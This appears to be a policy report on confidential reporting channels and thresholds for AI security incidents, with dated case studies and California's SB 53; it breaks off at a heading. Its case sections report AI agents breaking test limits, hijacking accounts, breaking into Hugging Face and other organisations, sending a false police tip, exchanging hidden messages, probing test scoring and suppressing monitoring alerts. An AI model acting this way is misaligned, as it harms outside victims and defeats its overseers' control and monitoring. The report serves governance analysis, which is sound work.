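# Confidential reporting channels for AI security incidents and their thresholds

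## AI security incidents and the parts of a reporting channel

An incident reporting channel is a standing way for someone who knows of a dangerous event to tell a body that can act on it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power had such channels long before AI did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) states that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI.

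An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI developer or its model, someone uses a model to attack others, or a model breaches a security boundary. The developer is often the first to know and may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. The main questions are therefore which incidents people should report to the authorities, confidentially or not, and whether they would report enough of them for a reporting channel to be useful.

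### Three kinds of incident

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. For example, an engineer who has handed in her notice might copy the weights of an unreleased model to a private drive over a weekend. Nobody outside the company is harmed that weekend, the model keeps working, and the company may never find out whether anyone ran the copy. This is an attack on a developer by a hostile insider. Tampering is also an attack on a developer. If an intruder plants false records in the training data, the developer can no longer vouch for the model, even though nothing was taken.

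Misuse, by contrast, can leave the developer's own systems intact. Suppose a criminal group opens forty accounts with an AI service under false names and has the model write tools for breaking into the systems of a chain of clinics. The developer's staff notice odd requests and close the accounts, perhaps without learning about the clinics. The clinics detect an intrusion but have no way to tell that a model was involved.

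A control incident is an event in which an AI agent (a model with software tools that let it carry out tasks by itself) takes significant actions, without instruction, that breach its operator's limits. For example, a developer might give an agent a programming task in a closed test environment and find the next morning that it has entered a university's server and read files there. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives much the same definition. It is guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence. Its title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order now requires US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported.

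*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a talk by two NIST staff members, proposed only two categories of incident, one for attacks on AI and one for harm from its misuse or malfunction. For reporting purposes, it seems better to separate misuse from control incidents. The culprit in a misuse case is outside the company, and a developer that reports it looks vigilant. In a control incident, the developer is the main witness and may also be at fault, which gives it much less reason to report the incident.

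The boundaries between kinds of incident are still unclear. An attacker can hide a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may obey it. Raunak and Cihon list this technique, called prompt injection, among attacks on AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that, under the agencies' guidance, the agent's action then counts as instructed and is not the primary cause of a control incident. But at the time, the operator may see only an agent doing something it should not. If each kind of incident carries its own reporting duty, the operator has to work out which kind occurred before it knows whom to tell.

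### What a channel consists of

In the example of the copied weights, somebody has to report the theft to a recipient. A rule has to settle whether the theft is serious enough to report, how soon the report is due and what it must contain. The sender will want to know what protection it gets, and the recipient has to decide what to do with the report. Most disputes about reporting concern one of these parts of the channel.

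Wei and Heim developed a more systematic scheme from the literature on nine US industries with established reporting systems. It has seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | For the copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Help other developers close the same gap, or penalise the company for leaving it open |
| Actors | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The company writes to an agency, or a colleague of the engineer does |
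| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Disputable, since nobody knows whether anyone has run the copy |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Depends on whether the law covers theft without injury |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Probably confidential |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | A warning to other developers, a public notice, an inspection or a fine |

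The scheme is a good checklist because earlier proposals were so incomplete. In the fuller version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) coded 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not address anonymity, and 18 did not address whether reporting would be compulsory. However, Wei and Heim studied only safety and rights incidents, reasoning that security incidents may need different processes. They also left out operational detail, so the table has no row for the deadline or the form.

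The policy goal of a reporting channel constrains nearly every other part of its design. To learn from incidents, an agency needs candid reports, including reports of embarrassing mistakes, but to hold companies to account it needs the power to punish them. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, because fines deter the people whose voluntary reports the agency needs. They propose several channels with one goal each, and a body without regulatory powers usually runs the channels meant for learning.

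Senders need not be developers. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the federal guidance for addressing organisations that train or test agents, when victims such as Hugging Face, an AI model-hosting platform that agents broke into in 2026, were doing neither at the time. A security firm executive with services to sell to such victims wrote the article, but the gap matters because, in the university example, the university's own administrators might notice the intrusion first. The guidance does treat telling affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as three separate practices, and a company can do any one of them without the others.

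Reporting is different from information sharing. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, describes sharing as continuous and running in several directions, whereas a report is a formal, one-way notice to an authority within a fixed time after an incident. The Forum warns against rules under which sharing would accidentally trigger a reporting duty, though it has an obvious interest in saying so because it runs a sharing scheme. Still, a company will probably share less if its lawyers fear that every technical exchange might start a legal deadline.

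That deadline is the reporting clock, which consists of the time allowed for a report and the moment that time starts. The starting moment can matter more than the length. Suppose the engineer copies the weights on 1 March, an alarm goes off on 20 March and an investigator confirms the theft on 10 April. A fifteen-day clock then runs out on 16 March, 4 April or 25 April, depending on which event starts it. If it starts with the theft, the deadline passes before anyone at the company knows there is something to report.

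The Frontier Model Forum also objects to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Wei and Heim suggest requiring severe incidents to be reported in phases, with a short first notice soon after discovery and corrections later. This addresses most of the objection, as long as the law does not penalise errors in the first notice.

Protection ranges from a promise not to publish the report to a safe harbour, which is a legal promise that a timely, honest report will not be used against the reporter, or will be used only within limits. Fear of liability can discourage reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits. Firms that expect litigation may also keep fewer records, which leaves them with less to report even when they want to.

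### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim rank events and conditions by how close they come to harm. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm, such as an agent's skill at breaking into computers. It becomes a situation when the system is in an environment where it could do damage, such as when someone runs that agent on a machine connected to an outside network. In a near miss, an event occurs but causes no harm, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control, as when the agent tries to break into a university's server while the server is down. In a harm event, the agent gets in and deletes a laboratory's data.

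Near misses and harm events leave traces, but hazards and situations are conditions, so someone has to look for them through audits or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Finding these lower-level categories therefore takes different people.

The main reason for a channel to accept reports of events that caused no harm is that they are much more common than harmful ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as frequent as harm events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and Wei and Heim make the comparison with AI only conditionally. But if the proportions are roughly similar, a channel that accepts only reports of harm will receive few reports, and its operators will learn slowly.

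The ladder fits security incidents imperfectly. Suppose the agent enters the university's server, reads a few files and damages nothing. Judged by harm, this is arguably a near miss. But the federal guidance reserves "near miss" for events that stopped short of an incident, and the agent has already broken its limits, which makes this a complete control incident. The copied weights are harder to classify. The theft is complete, but any damage may come years later, caused by people the developer cannot observe. In Wei and Heim's terms, the theft has moved a hazard into a new environment, so the result is a "situation", which they do not count as an incident. A reporting rule that adopted their ladder unchanged could therefore rank the theft of a frontier model below a failed login.

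### Three types of threshold

A reporting threshold is the test an event must meet before a report is required. An outcome threshold is met only when a stated harm, such as death or injury, has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares laws and databases, notes that the European Union's definition of a "serious incident" works mainly in this way. It also reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Outcome thresholds are easy to apply and keep the number of reports small, but they are nearly useless as a warning. On the facts given so far, a threshold of death or injury would catch none of the three invented cases.

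An event threshold is met when a stated kind of event occurs, whether or not harm follows. "Unauthorised copying of model weights" would cover the engineer's theft as soon as the company discovered it, and "entry by an agent into a system outside the test" would cover the university case. Misuse is harder to define as an event. Services may receive bad requests all the time, and it is unclear whether the event is the request, the answer, the closing of the account or the attack on the clinics. A low event threshold could produce more reports than the recipient has the staff to read.

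Other thresholds use words such as "significant", "material" or "reasonably foreseeable", which the reporter must interpret. These thresholds can cover events that no legislator foresaw, but the company decides whether its own conduct falls under them. Wei and Heim describe how US car manufacturers denied that defects existed or were related to safety when the road-safety regulator's requirements for handing over documents on defects were unclear. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed.

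Exact wording alone does not ensure that companies report serious incidents. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

Laws mix these types of threshold, sometimes within one definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that under California's law, theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count before any harm occurs if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The first clause sets an outcome threshold, while the second requires both an event and a judgement about risk.

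Definitions can do the same thing less visibly. In Raunak and Cihon's proposal, an attack on an AI system qualifies as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system, but misuse or malfunction qualifies only if it "caused harm". The agent that looked around the university's server and left would not have qualified. NIST may have changed its view since then. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the report on the workshop where Raunak and Cihon spoke, lists "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction, though still as sources of harm.

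### Who must report, and who learns the name

Failing to report can bring penalties under a mandatory system but generally has no formal consequences under a voluntary one. Dixon and Frase (2024) add a third type, citizen reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdog organisations report what they have seen. Their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposes running all three together under one central set of minimum requirements, with an independent agency to investigate significant cases.

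CSET argues that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each fail when used alone. Mandates reach only the organisations and events that the law names. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Citizen reporting depends on what outsiders can see, and in 2024 only two organisations were actively collecting AI incidents this way. This last limit is severe for security incidents, because a member of the public might notice an agent's strange messages but has no way to notice that model weights have been stolen. The hybrid model therefore depends much more on companies and their employees for security incidents than it would for harmful chatbot advice.

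Confidentiality is a separate choice. The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but may not disclose it freely, whereas the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. Wei and Heim put "de-identified" in the same category as "anonymous", but the two protect people differently. De-identification means removing details that would reveal the person or organisation concerned, and the recipient can do this after reading the original report and asking questions. Anonymous senders are safer from the start, but following up with them is difficult or impossible. That trade-off may be worthwhile for individual employees. Anonymity mostly doesn't work for companies, because so few of them train frontier models that a description of the incident would often identify the sender. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, most mandatory systems for organisations were open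 or confidential.

A confidential report can include information that would be reckless to publish, such as an unrepaired weakness, a suspect's name or an early guess about what happened. The recipient can warn other developers without alerting the thief. But a confidential report does not reach people whom nobody thought to tell. The clinics in the misuse example might learn what happened to them only from a public notice, because the developer does not know they exist. Outsiders can also check public reports against other evidence and use them to compare companies. They can see whether the authority acted, which is hard to judge when every report stays secret.

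### How events drop out

An event has to pass through several steps to become a report, and the design of the channel affects only some of them. First, somebody has to notice the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents occurred in running services, so the figure is at best a rough guide to thefts and intrusions, where the attacker may be trying to hide. Next, staff have to recognise the event as an incident and decide that it meets the threshold. Then someone has to send the report, even if legal advice or commercial concerns favour waiting. Companies may not take part even when a channel is available. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies joined a confidential programme modelled on the one in aviation.

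A channel's capture rate is the share of relevant events that end up as reports. It is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the events that went unnoticed.

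## Incidents from 2023 to 2026 and when authorities were told

Companies, journalists and outside researchers have documented ten AI security incidents well enough to test a reporting channel on them. One was an attack on a developer, one was misuse by a spy group, and the other eight, all from 2026, were control incidents. Four dates matter in each case: when it happened, when somebody detected it, when an authority or a victim was first told, and when the public learned of it.

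The gaps between these dates can have different causes. If a developer takes ten weeks to notice what its agent did, the problem is monitoring, and a reporting deadline that starts at detection won't shorten that delay. A deadline might solve the problem when a developer notices at once but tells nobody.

### An intrusion at OpenAI and a spying campaign

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that the hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not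 tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The article appeared in July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

The executives may have been right about the hacker, but they made that judgement alone. The FBI, which is better able to find out who is behind an intrusion, had no chance to check it at the time. The company knew about the intrusion by April 2023 at the latest, so the delay was its own choice.

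Anthropic detected a misuse case in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. A group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was working for the Chinese state. The operators posed as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80 to 90% of the work.

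Over about ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities while it kept investigating. It published an account of the case about two months after detection. One would expect prompt notice when the misuse is by outsiders. However, all of these dates come from Anthropic, which did not name the targets, so others cannot check when each target was notified.

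### Warnings inside OpenAI before the break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is by far the best documented of the ten cases. OpenAI described most of the events that led up to it in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. Agents in training had begun leaving files on an internal service that supplied them with software, and the first known file dates from 20 April. By mid-May the agents were leaving notes there for one another, such as a request for a file that one of them needed to finish its task. On 26 May agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended, and around the same time an internal team saw both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

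On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator rights over a service running JFrog's software the day before, and they kept using them until their traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found the unauthorised administrator and took the service offline. OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability on 6 July. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

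The June takeover belongs in the test set as a separate incident. OpenAI has described no harm to outsiders from it, but the agents had plainly broken their operator's limits. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the federal definition of a control incident does not require an outside victim. OpenAI's message to JFrog was not an incident report in this sense. A software maker can fix a flaw without knowing that AI agents found it on their own and used it for more than a week.

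Different people at OpenAI had therefore seen different parts of the problem. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how much agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. OpenAI now concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing severity levels that will determine when staff must escalate. A legal duty to report would probably have made little difference in June, because the people who handled the alert did not think they had anything to report.

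In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found an even earlier warning. OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Two other experts found his evidence consistent with the agents' known behaviour. The researchers thought that the agents had been probing the network for ways in, but saw no sign that they had succeeded. OpenAI's August report had disclosed the use of a stolen credential on 13 May, but it dated the earliest confirmed file written to an outside platform to 26 May, almost two weeks after the files that Wiedermann-Moeller found.

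About four months after the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged, OpenAI told Hugging Face about it privately. He argued that catching it in May could have prevented the July break-in. That is possible, but OpenAI had clearer warnings on 27 June and 5 July and restarted the tests anyway.

### The break-in and the order in which people learned of it

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and remained active there until 13 July. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, collected production credentials, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests they were trying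 to pass. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff then used AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model behind it.

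The day of detection is uncertain. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, detection would have been on 11 July. The difference would matter legally, because a 72-hour deadline counted from detection would have expired on 14 July if detection was on 11 July, but on 16 July at the earliest if it was on 13 July or later.

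| Date in July 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15, or possibly 11 | Hugging Face | An unknown AI agent system had broken in |
| By 16 | Law enforcement, reportedly the FBI | The same, from Hugging Face |
| 16 | The public | The same, from Hugging Face's notice |
| 19 | OpenAI's security staff | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies were investigating the same agents |
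| 21 | The public | OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in |
| By 23 | Michael Kratsios, the US president's technology adviser | An OpenAI model had caused the hack |
| 28 | The public | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services |

When OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face, on 17 July, it did not yet know that it was responsible for the attack. It wrote as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

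OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Shortly after noon (UTC) on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests. The alert came from other agents that had started attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Until then, the two companies had been investigating separately. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

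This explains why the parties described the discovery so differently. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. In a letter to the company on 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) stressed that OpenAI had identified its own products as the source only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Both statements fit the chronology, because OpenAI detected the misbehaving agents without help but needed Hugging Face's evidence to learn what they had done.

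*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (24 July), reports that Hugging Face called the FBI before getting OpenAI's alert. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not name any. One may be the article's date for the companies' first contact, around 20 July.

It is less clear when OpenAI itself told the US government. On 23 July, The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the bureau declined to comment. OpenAI and the White House cyber office had not replied by publication. The same day, a White House official said that Kratsios had been briefed (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). A senior official therefore knew within two days of the public announcement, but this does not establish that OpenAI formally notified any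 agency before the announcement.

OpenAI published quickly, one day after it made the connection. Most of the delay came before that. OpenAI messaged Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion began and twelve days after the agents regained internet access. Counted from the alert of 27 June, the delay was 23 days.

### What the later reports changed

The announcement of 21 July was far from complete. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had previously missed. Hugging Face published a long reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's update a day later was much less detailed, a contrast Forlini (2026) drew in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. But the update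 did disclose the four accounts on other services for the first time. OpenAI had used the days since the 21 July announcement to look for further victims.

Fuller accounts followed on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covered the attack but left out the probing in May, the takeover in June and the alert of 19 July, which an investigator would need to examine to learn why OpenAI had missed the warnings.

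METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement had described the models as going to extreme lengths to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A first notice on 21 July would therefore have had an incomplete list of victims and a doubtful account of the cause. These problems justify accepting later corrections, but they don't justify waiting five weeks to give any notice.

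Officials did not necessarily receive more information than the public. On 10 August, Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for information. According to a follow-up letter from his office, the company responded by pointing to its conference talk, its blog post and the published reports. OpenAI may have had good reasons to refer him to finished documents, but a confidential channel would add little if companies used it only to forward material they had already published.

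OpenAI also estimates that a monitoring system it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and about its own product. If the estimate is right, earlier detection would have helped Hugging Face more than any reporting deadline, because staff could have stopped the tests before the breach.

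Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A prosecutor would probably struggle to show that OpenAI intended the access. Still, a company's lawyers will consider whether it could be charged before they approve a candid report to the government.

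### Other breaches by agents under test

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 systems installed it, including one belonging to a security vendor. According to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

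That makes the case hard to classify. If someone tells an agent to attack a simulated company and the company turns out to be real, the agent has arguably followed its instructions and the people who set up the test have made the mistake. The victims would want to know either way. Three to four months passed between the earliest of these tests and publication.

Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and Google took roughly four months to confirm it, according to TechRadar. "Confirm" could mean that Google spent those months establishing the facts or that it knew them earlier and delayed admitting them, which a regulator would treat very differently.

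Anthropic's visa application incident is better documented. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, according to Hoefer. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department processed none of the applications and found no compromise of its systems.

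The harm was slight, perhaps some wasted processing capacity, but the application from May was more than four months old when the department heard of it. Anthropic's public report did not name the systems involved, yet the press identified the State Department the day it was published, and a department official supplied the numbers. Omitting a victim's name gives little protection if the victim can speak publicly. The White House's AI task force responded by declaring such disclosures mandatory.

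On 18 July an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Of all the cases, this one most clearly separates delay in detection from delay in reporting. TechRadar reports that detection took 72 days, which puts it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police in early October, and they criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. The case was public by 9 October, so at most eleven days passed between detection and notice, and nearly all of the delay was in detection. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of detection, the police would have been told about a week sooner at most.

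The police had received the false tip in July, but they may not have been able to tell that an AI agent sent it. Only Anthropic's records could show where it came from. In the meantime, the police could have spent time on a lead that nobody had meant to give them.

OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that administers the country's public health insurance. TechRadar reports this figure but not the date OpenAI discovered the breach, so it is unclear whether the company was unaware of it for most of that time or knew and did not report it. In either case, the agency would have had only six days left to save the evidence if it deleted its system logs after 90 days, as TechRadar notes many organisations do.

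The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. This probably refers at least in part to the Australian breach. Of the ten cases, that breach seems to have come closest to ordinary citizens' private data, although the portal breach alone does not show that agents read anyone's medical records.

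### Thirty accounts and eighty losses of control

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, by TechRadar's count. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. The rest presumably resembled the June takeover at OpenAI, in which agents broke rules inside the company's own network.

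California alleges a much larger number at a single company. According to its complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the office has also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The two descriptions may not cover the same events, because an agent that ignores a limit but never touches another computer is arguably out of control, yet few security officers would call that a cyber incident. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and no court has tested the allegations.

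The 30 accounts and 80 alleged incidents don't show what share of incidents developers publish, because the accounts come from four companies, the allegation concerns only one, and a single account can cover many events. Anthropic's visa case involved 20 separate submissions, and Google's involved three companies. If all 30 accounts were OpenAI's and each described one event, at least 50 events would be missing from the public record. The gap could be much smaller if each account described several events.

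The public record is probably incomplete, by an unknown amount. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the figure is higher than what OpenAI has disclosed publicly and what outside researchers have found. On 28 July, OpenAI had written that its models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services in "a small number of cases". The later admission may be consistent with that statement, which concerned one kind of access and came before the company had finished its review.

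A second figure of "over 80" comes from a TechRadar article, which estimates that the true number of unauthorised actions at the four companies together is probably that high. The estimate is based on the writer's own tally of company reports and documented instances, but the article does not include the list. It should not be taken as confirming California's number, since the two cover different companies.

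### Dates and delays in ten public cases

Every case in the test set became public, so the set is not a random sample of AI security incidents. A victim published one case, an outside researcher uncovered another, and a newspaper revealed a third that the company had decided not to disclose. Developers disclosed several others themselves. The set contains no incidents that went unnoticed or that companies reported in confidence and never published, so the table would omit a confidential channel's most successful cases.

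The set also contains no thefts of model weights, but this is weak evidence that such thefts are rare, because an insider who copies a file may leave no outside victim to report it. After the Hugging Face break-in, developers and outside researchers looked harder for earlier incidents, and OpenAI's review found accounts on other services that the company had not known about. The concentration of cases in 2026 therefore does not prove that agents suddenly became much more dangerous that spring.

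Some agents may even interfere with the evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites the Attorney General as saying that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such incidents would be especially likely to go uncounted.

For the same reason, the table is not a sound basis for calculating a typical delay. It omits incidents that developers have not yet detected, whose delays are still growing. Journalists may also cover embarrassingly late notices more than prompt ones, which would bias the set in the other direction. "Not given" means that the sources cited above for the case do not give the date. Where they give only a month, the delay is a range.

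| Incident | Event | Detection | First notice to an authority or victim | Publication | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | None reported before publication | July 2024 | About 15 months from the staff meeting to publication |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | November 2025 | About two months from detection to publication |
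| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Not given | Not given | 30 July 2026 | Three to four months from the earliest tests to publication |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | From 13 May 2026 | September 2026, by an outside researcher | September 2026, about the probing | Partly on 26 August, more fully in September 2026 | About four months from event to notice |
| Gemini breaches three companies | May 2026 | Not given | Not given | About September 2026 | About four months from event to confirmation |
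| Anthropic model files visa forms | May and August 2026 | Not given | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 130–160 days from event to notice for the May form; 38–68 for the August forms |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | 26 June 2026 | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | None reported; software maker told of the flaw on 6 July | 26 August 2026 | 9 days from event to full detection; 61 to publication |
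| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face: 13–15 July, or possibly 11 July; OpenAI: 19–20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from the victim; Hugging Face on 20 July, from OpenAI | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | At most 5 days from event to law enforcement; 9 to OpenAI's notice |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | About 28 September 2026 | Early October 2026 | By 9 October 2026 | 72 days from event to detection; at most 11 more to notice |
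| OpenAI agents breach the Medicare portal | Not given | Not given | 84 days after the event | By October 2026 | 84 days from event to notice |

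## California's duty to report critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Although OpenAI is a San Francisco company and its agents had attacked another company without instruction, state officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

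*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind the act. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and uses that evidence to write better policy later. A California Assembly analysis called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. But if the aim is to gather evidence, the state needs reports of some events that did not end in disaster, which the act's definitions mostly exclude.

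### Who has to report

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, contains the text of the act. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

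All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but under the act only large ones face a civil penalty if they don't. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue cut-off for large developers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Large developers can face the same penalty for breaking their own published safety frameworks. Each framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A serious incident could therefore reveal a violation of the act even if the incident was not reportable, but the company has no duty to tell the state about that violation.

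Victims have no duty to report either. SB 53 places obligations only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A victim can report as a member of the public, but the state's form must include an explanation of why the incident qualifies. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, so it could not have said whether a frontier model was involved.

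### What counts as a critical safety incident

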